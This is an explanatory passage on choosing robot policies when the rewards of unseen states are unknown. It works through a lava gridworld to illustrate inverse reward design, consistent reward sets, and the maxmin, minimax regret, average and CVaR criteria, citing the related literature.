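# Choosing a policy when the reward of unseen states is unknown: maxmin, regret and simple baselines

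## The problem and the concepts needed to state it

Planning methods in artificial intelligence usually start from a reward function, which assigns a number to every state an agent can reach. The agent then looks for the course of action with the highest total reward. People write reward functions for particular environments, and the agent may later end up in a different one. The question is how the agent should act when it can reach kinds of states for which nobody specified a reward.

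*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that must drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot comes to lava. The perception system has never processed anything like it but still gives it a label. The planner treats the reward attached to that label like any other, so the robot may well drive into the lava.

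Alice never decided what reward lava should get. Her function is a proxy reward, meaning the reward a designer wrote down, which may differ from what the designer wants in situations they didn't foresee. The proxy reflects her preferences about dirt and grass, but its value for lava is an accident of the classifier, so maximising it harder doesn't help. Leaving lava's entry blank doesn't help either, since most software treats a blank as zero. If every step on dirt has a negative reward, zero makes lava the most attractive ground on the map.

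### A grid with six cells

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Here is an MDP small enough to work out by hand:

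| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | dirt (start) | lava | target |
| **Bottom** | dirt | grass | dirt |

The robot moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and stays where it is if it drives into the outer wall. The run ends when it reaches the target. A reward that arrives *t* steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1 (0.9 in this example). Discounting favours earlier rewards and keeps the total finite even if the robot never stops. Some authors, including Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead end the run after a fixed number of steps.

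A feature is a measured property of a state. This grid has four features, one per terrain type, each equal to 1 on its own terrain and 0 elsewhere. The weight of a feature is the reward per unit of it, so the reward of a state *s* is w·φ(s), the sum of each feature's value times its weight. Suppose Alice sets the weight of dirt to −1, grass to −2 and the target to 10, but never thinks about the weight of lava, ℓ.

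On the direct route through the lava, the robot is on dirt at step 0, on lava at step 1 and at the target at step 2, so it collects 1 unit of dirt, 0.9 of lava and 0.81 of target. The detour along the bottom row passes dirt, dirt, grass, dirt and target, so the robot collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.729 = 2.629 units of dirt, 0.81 of grass and 0.6561 of target. These totals are the feature counts of a policy, written μ, which much of the literature calls "feature expectations".

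The reason for bothering with them is a short derivation that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out. The value of a policy is the expected sum of γ^t R(s_t) over all steps. Replace R(s_t) by w·φ(s_t), and since w is the same at every step, pull it out of the sum. What remains inside is μ, so

value = w·μ.

Everything about the map and the robot's movements goes into μ, and everything about what anybody wants goes into w. For the grid this gives:

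| Policy | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Target | Value if ℓ = 0 | Value if ℓ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| Detour | 2.629 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.656 | 2.312 | 2.312 |
| Fair coin between them | 1.815 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.733 | 4.706 | 0.206 |

The direct route is worth 7.1 + 0.9ℓ and the detour is worth 2.312 regardless of ℓ, so the detour is better only if ℓ is below −5.32. If ℓ exceeds 1, the best policy is to drive into the lava and stay there by pushing against the wall forever. The best policy therefore depends on a number that was never considered. If the perception system can only choose from Alice's labels, it will classify lava as dirt (−1), grass (−2) or target (10). All three rewards are above −5.32, so on this map the robot drives into the lava whichever label is chosen.

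The identity also explains why testing on Alice's own maps could never have exposed the gap. If dirt replaces the lava cell, every policy has a lava count of zero, so ℓ is multiplied by zero and drops out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also observe that every weight on lava produces the same behaviour in the training environment, so the data can't show whether the designer hates lava or doesn't mind it.

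In this notation, one can be uncertain about the weight of lava only if some feature distinguishes lava from dirt. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018), whose gridworld is the central case for what follows, allows the deployment map to differ from the demonstration map, but both must use the same list of features. The feature vector therefore has an entry for the missing terrain from the start, even though that terrain never appears in the demonstrations.

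A finer description than feature counts is sometimes necessary. The visitation frequency f(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action *a* in state *s*. For the detour, f is 1 for "down" in the start cell, 0.9 for "right" in the cell below it, 0.81 for "right" on the grass and 0.729 for "up" in the last dirt cell. The frequencies for a state must sum to the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. The grass cell, for instance, gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Summing the frequencies over all cells of one terrain gives the feature count for that terrain.

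The frequencies also determine the policy. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, divide f(s,a) by the total for state *s* to get the probability of each action there. A program can therefore search over frequencies, which obey linear constraints, and compute the policy afterwards.

When moves can fail, the counts are no longer simple powers of 0.9. If "right" failed one time in ten in the start cell and left the robot where it was, the dirt count of the direct route would rise from 1 to 1/(1 − 0.09), about 1.099. The identity value = w·μ would still hold. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) notes that when features lie between 0 and 1, no count can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The policy that stays in the lava has a lava count of 9.

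### Tossing a coin before setting off

The robot can also choose between two policies at random, by tossing a coin once at the start and following the chosen policy to the end. Abbeel and Ng use this construction. The mixture's expected feature counts are the average of the two policies' expected counts, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. The last row of the table above is for a fair coin.

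The set of achievable feature counts is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because some coin achieves each point on that line. The corners of the set come from deterministic policies. There are finitely many of these (five cells with four actions each make 4^5 = 1,024 in the small grid, many with identical counts), so the set is a polytope, a flat-sided body with finitely many corners. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) calls it the "feature expectations polytope". Huang and colleagues work on a 50 by 50 map, where the number of deterministic policies has about 1,500 digits. The polytope still has at most one dimension per feature, so much of the later computation is done on the polytope.

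The robot doesn't have to toss a coin and remember the result. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to convert any such mixture into a stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. One way is to average the visitation frequencies of the policies in the mixture and apply the division described above. In the six-cell grid, the robot then goes right or down with equal probability in the start cell.

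If the reward is fully known, randomizing gains nothing. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is always among the best. Randomizing can help when the reward is unknown. Suppose a robot must choose between a path across lava and a path across ice, and knows only that one of them gives a reward of −10 and the other gives 0. If it commits to either path, it could receive −10. If it flips a fair coin, its expected reward is −5 whichever path is the bad one. On any single run it still receives either −10 or 0, so the coin offers little protection to someone who cares about that run rather than the average.

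### The imagined opponent

The fork already has the structure of a game. In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum worked out the case with a real opponent in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. In their example, a robot playing laser tag has to reach a goal while spending as little time as possible in view of a sensor it cannot detect. An adversary places the sensor in one of four locations, facing one of eight directions. They write this as a matrix with one row for each deterministic policy and one column for each possible vector of costs. The robot's best plan is a probability distribution over several paths. The adversary's best strategy is also a probability distribution, in which the four most likely sensor placements have probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11.

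Unknown rewards fit the same form. The agent picks a policy, and so a point μ in the polytope. The opponent picks weights w from the consistent reward set, which contains all reward functions that agree with the agent's information. The agent receives w·μ and the opponent receives −w·μ, so whatever one side gains the other loses, which is what makes the game zero-sum. Suppose the agent's information is that ℓ lies somewhere between −10 and 0. Against the direct route the opponent chooses −10 and holds the agent to −1.9. Against the detour no choice of ℓ makes any difference, and the agent gets 2.312. The agent takes the detour. (Preferring the policy with the best worst case is the maxmin criterion, one of several on offer.)

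The opponent gains no advantage by moving second in this kind of game. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, applied von Neumann's minmax theorem, which allows the two players to swap turns without changing the value of the game. In the grid, if the opponent commits first to any ℓ below −5.32, the agent's best reply is the detour, which again gives 2.312. The theorem applies in general because policies can be randomised. At the fork, an opponent who moves second can always impose a penalty of 10 on a fixed path, while an agent who moves second can always avoid the penalty. Only using the coin to choose the path removes this difference.

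The opponent is a device for stating the guarantee that the policy is worth at least 2.312, whichever reward in the set is the true one. No one actually inspects the robot's plan and chooses the weight that hurts most. McMahan and colleagues illustrate the same mathematics with an example that has no adversary. Three judges evaluate a welding robot, one on speed, one on power consumption and one on precision, and each can eliminate it. A policy that maximises the lowest of the three scores is also the solution to a game against an adversary. The guarantee requires the true reward to be in the set. If the true ℓ lies outside the assumed range, the policy may be worth less than 2.312.

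### Neighbouring problems

Research on robust MDPs mostly concerns unknown transition probabilities, where the agent isn't sure which states its actions will lead to. In the identity, unknown transitions make μ uncertain, whereas unknown rewards make w uncertain and leave the polytope unchanged. Regan and Boutilier argue that the distinction also matters in practice, because a domain's dynamics tend to be stable and a system can learn them from recorded transitions, while rewards reflect users' goals, which vary from one user to the next. Huang and colleagues add that planning against worst-case transitions gives very pessimistic policies.

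Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, would let the robot learn about lava by driving into it, but only if a reward signal arrived after each step. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction", since outside of games and other simple settings no instrument measures what a user wanted. A thermometer can measure the lava's heat, but not Alice's opinion of it. McMahan and colleagues assume that the robot can't observe the costs in dispute, and they defend the assumption for two situations: observation is impossible, or it comes too late to act on. Both plausibly apply to lava. They admit the drawback that their planner will never check whether a path is under surveillance before following it. The large benefit is that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, whereas adding observations would make it a partially observable MDP,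 a notoriously hard class of problem.

Copying an expert is the problem most similar to this one and the easiest to confuse with it. Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose feature counts are close to those of a demonstrator. If the distance is at most ε, the policy's value is within ε of the expert's under any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so the method works without identifying the true reward. Syed and Schapire point out that this guarantee is two-sided, so it also prevents the policy from doing much better than the expert, even when the expert does badly. They therefore maximise the policy's worst-case margin over the expert. When there is no expert, they set the expert's feature counts to zero, which gives the game described above.

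Huang and colleagues separate the two aims with a small example. An expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. An apprentice required to match the expert under every candidate must also take the top route, because the bottom route is worth 10 less under the first reward. An agent that maximizes its guaranteed total takes the bottom route and secures 90 instead of 70. That agent still uses the demonstration as evidence about which rewards are possible, and can apply this evidence to a map the expert never crossed.

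### The order of the work

Someone facing Alice's problem first states what is known, either as a set of rewards that remain possible or as a probability distribution over them. They then choose a criterion, because the policy that is best in the worst case may not be the one that has the least regret or does best on average. A program computes the policy, exactly if the MDP is small and approximately if it isn't. They must then compare this policy with simple alternatives on maps with unseen terrain, since a crude rule may avoid lava just as well. Finally, they ask a person about the rewards that matter most and run the computation again with the answer. For this step, Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward of a given action in a given state exceeds some number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key because, under any criterion, a robot that avoids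 lava by avoiding everything unfamiliar will also drive past a giant pot of gold.

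## Stating which rewards are still possible

The consistent reward set, which much of the literature calls the "feasible set", can be based on several kinds of information. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each demonstration, comparison or stated fact as a condition on the reward. The consistent set contains the rewards that satisfy every condition, so more information can shrink this set but never enlarge it. When rewards are linear in the features, most of the conditions are linear inequalities in w, so the set is convex.

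### Statements and demonstrations

In the simplest case, a person states limits on the reward weights. Huang and colleagues write such a statement as c·w ≥ b, where w is the vector of weights, c is a vector of known numbers and b is a known threshold. If the person limits each weight separately, for example by putting lava between −10 and 0, the possible weights form a box. The person can also limit the total reward of a whole run. If Alice is sure that the direct route across the lava is worth at least 3, then c is the vector of feature counts for that route and b is 3. Given her weights for dirt, grass and the target, the lava weight ℓ must then be at least −4.56.

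People rarely know many such inequalities, but they can often show how they would act. Suppose an expert acts in a training environment with feature counts μ_E. Huang and colleagues don't require the expert to be perfect. They assume that the expert's policy is worth at most ε less than the best policy under the true reward, so the consistent set contains every w with

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε for every achievable μ.

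There are infinitely many achievable μ, but a program can test a candidate w by solving the MDP with it and comparing the best value with the expert's. Another version requires the expert to reach a fraction 1 − ε of the best value, which works if that value is positive.

On the map where Alice tested her robot, the six-cell grid with dirt in place of lava, a perfect expert (ε = 0) drives straight to the target. If Alice fixes the target's weight at 10, the weights still possible are exactly those where dirt and grass are each at most 1. A robot that stands forever on ground worth 1 per step collects 10, as much as the target gives, so it would never leave ground worth more than that. The demonstration sets no lower limit for either terrain. It also doesn't show that dirt is better than grass, because the map had no shortcut across grass for the expert to decline.

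Experts in other environments can fill such gaps. In Huang and colleagues' model, each expert *i* acts in their own MDP, comes within ε_i of the best policy there, and has the same reward weights as the others. The agent keeps only the weights that satisfy every expert's constraints. Suppose a second expert drives on a map whose top middle cell is grass and whose bottom row is all dirt, and cuts across the grass. The detour over dirt can't be better than the route across the grass, so 1 − g ≤ 2.71 × (1 − d), where d and g are the weights of dirt and grass. If the weight of dirt is −1, the weight of grass must now be at least −4.42.

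Huang and colleagues tried such a combination on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They marked two stretches of the track, one on each side of the centre, and hid their rewards from the agent. Expert A was a policy for a track with only the left stretch, where each step had a reward of −2. Expert B was a policy for a track with only the right stretch, where each step had a reward of +2. An agent given only A's policy kept to a narrow band slightly right of the centre and avoided both stretches. With both policies, it used a wider range that extended further right. The evidence is a plot of where the cart spent its time, and the solver was approximate, but the change is in the direction the theory predicts. Combining the policies this way assumes that both experts share one set of reward weights. If their weights differ, the intersection may contain neither expert's weights.

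### Comparisons

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge which of two trajectories is better. If they prefer ω² to ω¹, then G(ω¹) ≤ G(ω²), where G is a trajectory's total reward. Lazzati and Metelli also include preferences between policies, which compare expected total reward instead. Both kinds of preference give the condition w·(μ² − μ¹) ≥ 0.

A graded version uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the person picks ω¹ with probability q = e^(G(ω¹)) / (e^(G(ω¹)) + e^(G(ω²))). Taking logarithms gives the equation G(ω¹) − G(ω²) = ln(q/(1 − q)), which narrows the set of possible rewards much further. This requires assuming that the model describes the person and that they answered often enough to determine q.

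The table shows these constructions for the six-cell grid with lava, assuming that Alice's weights for dirt, grass and the target are correct and that ℓ could initially be any value from −10 to 0.

| Information | What remains for ℓ |
|---|---|
| The direct route is worth at least 3 | −4.56 to 0 |
| A perfect expert drives through the lava | −5.32 to 0 |
| A perfect expert takes the detour | −10 to −5.32 |
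| An expert with ε = 1 takes the detour | −10 to −4.21 |
| A person prefers the detour | −10 to −5.32 |
| A person picks the detour nine times in ten | −7.76 exactly |
| An expert drives on a map without lava | −10 to 0 |

A plain preference for the detour lowers the highest possible reward for lava but leaves the lowest at −10. This evidence doesn't affect a planner that considers only the lowest value. Only evidence that lava is tolerable can change its plan.

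### Terrain missing from the demonstrations

An expert on a map without lava leaves the range of ℓ untouched, because every policy there has a lava count of 0. The same holds for any feature *j* that never occurs in the training environment. The constraint w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε multiplies its weight w_j by 0 on both sides, so no number of experts in such environments can raise or lower it. If someone has limited w_j to between l and u, independently of the other weights, the consistent set is a product:

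consistent set = K × [l, u],

where K contains the values of the known weights that pass the expert constraints. On the deployment map, a policy has some count μ_j of the unseen feature, which is never negative. Its lowest possible value is therefore the minimum of the known part over K, plus l·μ_j. The worst case always puts the unseen weight at l, so a maxmin planner acts exactly as if somebody had told it that unseen terrain has reward l.

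Whoever sets l thus decides how heavily the robot penalizes unseen terrain. With Alice's other weights known, the robot drives through the lava if l is −5 and goes around it if l is −6, since the two routes are equally good when l is −5.32. One way to choose l is to ask how much ordinary ground the robot should cross to avoid one unfamiliar cell. Without discounting, if dirt is −1 and l is −10, the robot will cross up to ten dirt cells in place of one lava cell.

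Huang and colleagues place all weights between −1 and 1 "without loss of generality". The scale is harmless, since multiplying all the weights and ε by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is better. But the limit is the only information the planner has about the reward of unseen terrain. In their gridworld, the four known terrains have rewards between −0.5 and 0, so with a lower limit of −1 the planner treats the fifth as at least twice as bad as any of them. In the example they show, the known rewards are −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. With a lower limit of −0.1, the planner would have treated the missing terrain as equal to the best of these and had no reason to avoid it.

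Terrain that the expert avoided constrains the reward, unlike terrain that was absent from the training map. If the map contains lava and the expert drives around it, some other policy on that map has a positive lava count, and the constraint for that policy puts an upper limit on ℓ.

The worst-case plan also depends on the known part, K. Suppose Alice never stated weights for dirt and grass, and the robot knows only that each lies between −10 and 0, like lava. Her expert's straight drive on the training map doesn't rule out −10 for either, so in the worst case dirt, grass and lava all have weight −10. The direct route is then worth −10.9 and the detour −27.8, because the detour is longer, so the robot drives through the lava. A worst-case planner takes a detour around unseen terrain only if it has good evidence that the familiar terrain is better.

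### Why the range has to be finite

It is tempting to leave the range open and let the data decide. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the set of rewards under which an expert's behaviour makes sense is unbounded. Without an added bound, they note, the worst-case decision regret is infinite for every policy. (Decision regret is the value of the best policy for a given reward minus the value of the chosen policy under that reward.)

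For example, suppose the robot in the six-cell grid takes the detour. If ℓ is a million, the best policy is to stay in the lava, which gives a lava count of 9, so the robot's regret is about nine million. This regret grows without limit as ℓ increases. The same is true of any policy that spends less than the maximum time in lava. For the policy that stays in the lava, regret grows without limit as ℓ goes to minus infinity.

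Worst-case loss can be unbounded even when there are no unseen states. If the expert is perfect, multiplying a consistent reward by any positive number gives another consistent reward. Multiplying by a thousand, for example, turns a policy's loss of 0.01 into a loss of 10. Only a policy that is optimal under every consistent reward avoids this.

The maxmin value is less sensitive to missing bounds. If only ℓ is unbounded, the detour still guarantees 2.312, but this requires a route that avoids lava with certainty. If the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction and every route passes close to lava, every policy has a positive lava count and a worst case of minus infinity.

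Someone has to choose a bound, and Lazzati and Metelli object that the choice isn't neutral. The worst-case method they discuss limits the reward of each action in each state to between −1 and 1, and they say it is unclear what bias these limits introduce compared with others. They also prove that, in some environments, one policy is optimal for a larger share of the allowed rewards than another. Their own alternative limits the values of states and the value lost by a single wrong action, instead of the rewards. Every deterministic policy is then optimal for an equal share of the allowed rewards, but this may no longer hold once the environment changes, which is when unseen terrain appears.

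A range can also come from similar states. Suppose the agent knows the rewards of some sampled states and assumes that rewards can't change faster than L per unit of distance. Then a new state *s* satisfies

R(s_i) − L × distance(s, s_i) ≤ R(s) ≤ R(s_i) + L × distance(s, s_i)

for every sample s_i. Fonteneau and co-authors use this kind of bound in their work on min-max generalisation, which plans for the worst case from a finite batch of observed transitions. If lava is 4 units from dirt (−1) and 3 units from grass (−2) according to the robot's sensors, then L = 2 puts ℓ between −8 and 4, while L = 1 puts it between −5 and 1. The robot goes round the lava in the first case and through it in the second. The samples can't settle which L is right. If dirt and grass are 2 units apart, L must be at least 0.5, but nothing in the data stops the reward from falling off a cliff somewhere nobody sampled.

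### Choosing ε

The allowance for an imperfect expert can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a clumsy expert takes the detour on Alice's lava-free map. Under her true weights this route is worth 2.312 and the straight one 6.2, so the expert falls short by 3.888. Let the target be worth 10 and let dirt and grass each lie between −10 and 0. The consistent set then depends on ε as follows:

| ε | Consistent values for dirt and grass |
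|---|---|
| Below 1.54 | None |
| From 1.54 to just below 3.89 | Some, but not Alice's true weights |
| From 3.89 to just below 16.93 | Alice's true weights and some others |
| 16.93 or more | The whole box |

A program can detect an empty set, but it can't determine whether a non-empty set contains the true reward. An empty set can serve as a warning only because the limits rule out a trivial reward. If dirt and grass were both allowed to be 1, every policy on this map would be worth exactly 10, so every expert would count as perfect and the set would never be empty. The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Huang and colleagues use ε = 0.5 with a target reward of 10 and a terrain penalty of at most 0.5 per step, so ε allows for roughly one wasted step on the worst terrain.

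Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, usually assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead give each demonstrator a declared limit on how far they fall short of optimal, build the consistent set for each, and intersect the sets. Their guarantees require that no declared limit excludes the true reward. All demonstrators act in the same environment, and the rewards of all state-action pairs are non-negative and sum to 1.

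One of their theorems gives a condition under which a new demonstrator is sure to shrink the set of possible rewards. One reward in the set is spread evenly over the Z state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and is zero elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators never leave those pairs, so they are all optimal under this reward. A newcomer who spends a share α of their discounted time elsewhere falls short by α/Z. If the newcomer's declared limit is smaller than that, this reward drops out of the set. With 100 visited pairs and α = 0.2, the limit has to be below 0.002, which looks strict mainly because the reward for each visited pair is only 0.01.

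Several poor demonstrators can be informative together. Kim and colleagues built a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the agent, and in one test each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. They picked a single reward from the consistent set and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under that reward. Averaged over 20 random maps, the shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the pooled behaviour, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

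Their sets always contain the constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good. Knowing by how much some demonstrators beat others rules it out. If A beats B by at least 0.01 and B beats C by at least 0.02, then the best policy beats the worst by at least 0.03 under every remaining reward. They also propose a penalty for state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited. With a margin δ, a policy that spends a share x of its time on such pairs falls short of the best by at least δx minus the smallest declared limit. This is a sensible way to express distrust of unfamiliar behaviour, but δ, like l, has to be set by hand.

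When nobody knows how far the demonstrators fall short, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. This could work for dirt and grass but can't help with lava, because validation maps without lava give the same result for any value of l.

### A distribution instead of a set

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the proxy reward itself as the evidence. Their method, inverse reward design, asks which true weights w would have led Alice to write down the proxy weights w̃ while she had a particular training environment in mind. They model her choice as

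P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the vector of expected feature counts of a robot that plans with w̃ in the training environment. A proxy is more likely the better the behaviour it produces there, judged by the true reward. The parameter β measures how good she is at this. Suppose she can write only two proxies, one that sends the robot straight across her lava-free map and one that sends it on the detour, with true values of 6.2 and 2.312. With β = 1 she writes the better one 98% of the time, with β = 0.1 about 60%, and with β = 0 she might as well toss a coin.

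Bayes' rule turns this model around:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior, the agent's belief about w before it sees the proxy, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) keeps the method from favouring weights that give every behaviour a high reward. Calculating Z(w) takes the most computation, because each proxy in the sum requires solving a planning problem.

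Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One sums over a finite sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with an integral over trajectories, raised to the power β:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

The whole fraction is then the β-th power of exp(w·φ̃)/∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ, which is the likelihood that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assigns to one demonstration with feature counts φ̃. Raising it to the power β gives the likelihood of β such demonstrations. In effect, the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment and treats that behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, where β is larger the more the robot trusts her.

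Every proxy produces a lava count of 0 on a lava-free map, so ℓ drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). If the prior treats ℓ as independent of the other weights, the agent's belief about ℓ does not change, at any level of trust β. This is the same product structure as before, with a prior distribution in place of the interval from l to u. A common way to turn the distribution back into a set is to draw samples and treat them as the only possible rewards. The worst lava weight the agent considers then depends on the number of samples. With a uniform prior on ℓ from −10 to 0, the lowest of *n* samples averages −10 + 10/(n + 1), which is −5 for one sample and −9 for nine.

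Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their model of Alice also treats her errors as independent, but real designers may make systematic errors.

### When no feature marks the new terrain

So far the feature vector has had an entry for lava. Suppose instead that the robot's sensors report only redness and greenness. The readings are (0.5, 0.5) for dirt and (0, 1) for grass. If dirt is worth −1 and grass −2, the weight of greenness must be −2 and the weight of redness 0. Lava's reading is (1, 0), so its reward is 0, higher than that of dirt or grass. Every reward in the consistent set gives lava this value, so a worst-case planner drives the robot into it. The true reward isn't in the set, and no choice of ε or l would include it.

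Adding a temperature sensor that reads 0 on dirt and grass and 1 on lava would make lava's reward uncertain again. The sensor's weight had no effect on reward in training, so the weight keeps its full prior range. More generally, the reward of new terrain remains uncertain to the extent that the terrain's sensor readings differ from every combination of readings seen before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where each terrain produces a noisy vector of 50 readings, none of which directly indicates lava. A robot that reasoned about rewards using the raw readings still mostly avoided lava. One that first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target did much worse, because the classifier discarded the readings that distinguish lava from other terrain.

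Redundant sensors can also leave the reward uncertain. If two sensors both detect grass and the target, and have always agreed in training, the data determine only the sum of their two weights for grass and the sum of their two weights for the target. A new cell that one sensor reads as grass and the other as the target can then have almost any reward, depending on how each sum is split between the sensors. Worst-case planning therefore has to guard against a low reward in that cell, even though each individual feature occurred in training.

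A designer can also add a feature that equals 1 wherever the classifier reports low confidence. This feature is almost always 0 in training, so the training data barely constrain its weight, and the designer can set a lower limit on that weight, as for any other unseen terrain. This works only if the classifier is unsure about lava. If it confidently labels lava as dirt, the new feature is 0 in the lava cells it was meant to flag.

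## Choosing a criterion: maxmin, regret or average

If the robot knows only that lava has a reward between −10 and 0, it needs a criterion to decide whether to cross the lava. A criterion is a rule for ranking policies when several rewards are still possible. With the same consistent reward set, the robot may take different routes under different criteria.

For example, an agent can take one of two routes, and rewards are not discounted. The long route crosses 12 dirt cells with a reward of −0.1 each, so it is worth −1.2. The short route crosses 4 dirt cells and 2 cells of an unseen terrain with a reward of u each, so it is worth −0.4 + 2u. The value of u is known only to lie between −0.5 and 0. The routes are equally good if u is −0.4. The short route is better by up to 0.8 if u is higher, and the long route is better by up to 0.2 if u is lower.

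### Four rules

Let W be the consistent reward set and let μ range over all achievable feature counts. The maxmin policy solves

max over μ of [ min over w in W of w·μ ].

In the worst case, u = −0.5, the short route is worth −1.4 and the long one −1.2, so a maxmin robot takes the long one. Choosing between them at random doesn't help. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its worst expected value is −1.2 − 0.2p, which is highest when p is 0.

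The minimax regret policy solves

min over μ of [ max over w in W of ( max over μ′ of w·μ′ − w·μ ) ].

The term with μ′ is the most that any policy could have earned under w. The short route's largest regret is 0.2, at u = −0.5, and the long route's is 0.8, at u = 0. To minimise its largest regret, a robot that has to commit to one route therefore takes the short one. If it may randomise and takes the short route with probability p, its expected regret is 0.2p at u = −0.5 and 0.8(1 − p) at u = 0. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.8, where both are 0.16.

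Maximising expected value requires a prior over the weights:

max over μ of E[w·μ] = max over μ of E[w]·μ.

When the robot maximizes average reward, only the mean of each weight matters. If u is uniform between −0.5 and 0, its mean is −0.25, the short route is worth −0.9 on average, and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't plan this way because it ignores the uncertainty their method was built to measure.

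The fourth rule also uses a prior but averages only over the worst fraction q of cases. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply it to unknown rewards under its usual name, conditional value at risk (CVaR). They write α for 1 − q. The value at risk, VaR_α, is the threshold that separates the worst fraction q from the rest, and

CVaR_α[X] = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α[X]]

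for a continuous distribution. In the example, the worst fraction q consists of the values of u from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.5q. The short route's average value over those cases is −1.4 + 0.5q, which exceeds −1.2 once q is above 40%. Setting q to 1 gives the ordinary average, and letting q shrink towards 0 gives maxmin.

Brown and colleagues give two reasons not to optimize the threshold itself (VaR): finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, and VaR ignores everything below the threshold. If there is a 4% chance that lava damages the robot, the 5% threshold is the same whether the robot is destroyed or only scratched.

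| Rule | Long route | Short route | Choice | Switches to the long route when the lower bound on u falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst value | −1.2 | −1.4 | Long | −0.4 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | −1.2 | −1.35 | Long | −0.42 |
| Mean of all cases | −1.2 | −0.9 | Short | −0.8 |
| Largest regret, no coin | 0.8 | 0.2 | Short | −0.8 |

### How the lower bound affects the choice

For the last column, let u lie between l and 0. A maxmin robot compares the short route's worst-case return, −0.4 + 2l, with the long route's return, −1.2, so it switches to the long route at l = −0.4. Under a uniform prior, the mean of u is l/2, so a robot that maximizes the average return switches at l = −0.8. The largest regret is −0.8 − 2l for the short route and 0.8 for the long route, so a robot that minimizes its largest regret also switches at l = −0.8.

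Minimax regret and the uniform average agree here because, with two routes and one unknown weight u, the difference between the routes is a linear function of u. Minimax regret compares the size of that difference at the two ends of the range. The differences at the ends are equal in size and opposite in sign exactly when the difference is zero at the midpoint, which is the mean of a uniform prior. With a skewed prior or a third route, the two criteria can disagree.

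If the robot may randomise, minimax regret moves it away from the short route gradually rather than abruptly. Once l is below −0.4, the robot takes the short route with probability 0.4/|l|, which is 0.8 for l = −0.5, 0.5 for l = −0.8 and 0.04 for l = −10.

When there is one unseen terrain and every other weight is known, maxmin, the average and CVaR each amount to running an ordinary planner with a single value of u. With the original range, that value is −0.5 for maxmin, −0.25 for the average and −0.475 for CVaR (the mean of the worst 10%). The three rules differ only in this value, and in this example the choice of route depends only on whether it is above or below −0.4. Minimax regret doesn't reduce to a single value of u, because a route's regret depends on which other routes exist.

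Suppose ice is a second unseen terrain, and the robot must cross either two lava cells or one lava cell and one ice cell. The weights for lava and ice are both uniform between −0.5 and 0. Both paths have a worst case of −1 and an average of −0.5, so neither maxmin nor the average can choose between them. But if the two weights are independent, CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of cases, is −0.95 for the lava path and −0.85 for the mixed one. CVaR therefore ranks the mixed path higher because it spreads the risk, as a diversified portfolio does in finance. This benefit shrinks if lava and ice tend to be bad together, and the robot has no data on whether they do.

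### Wald, Savage and Milnor

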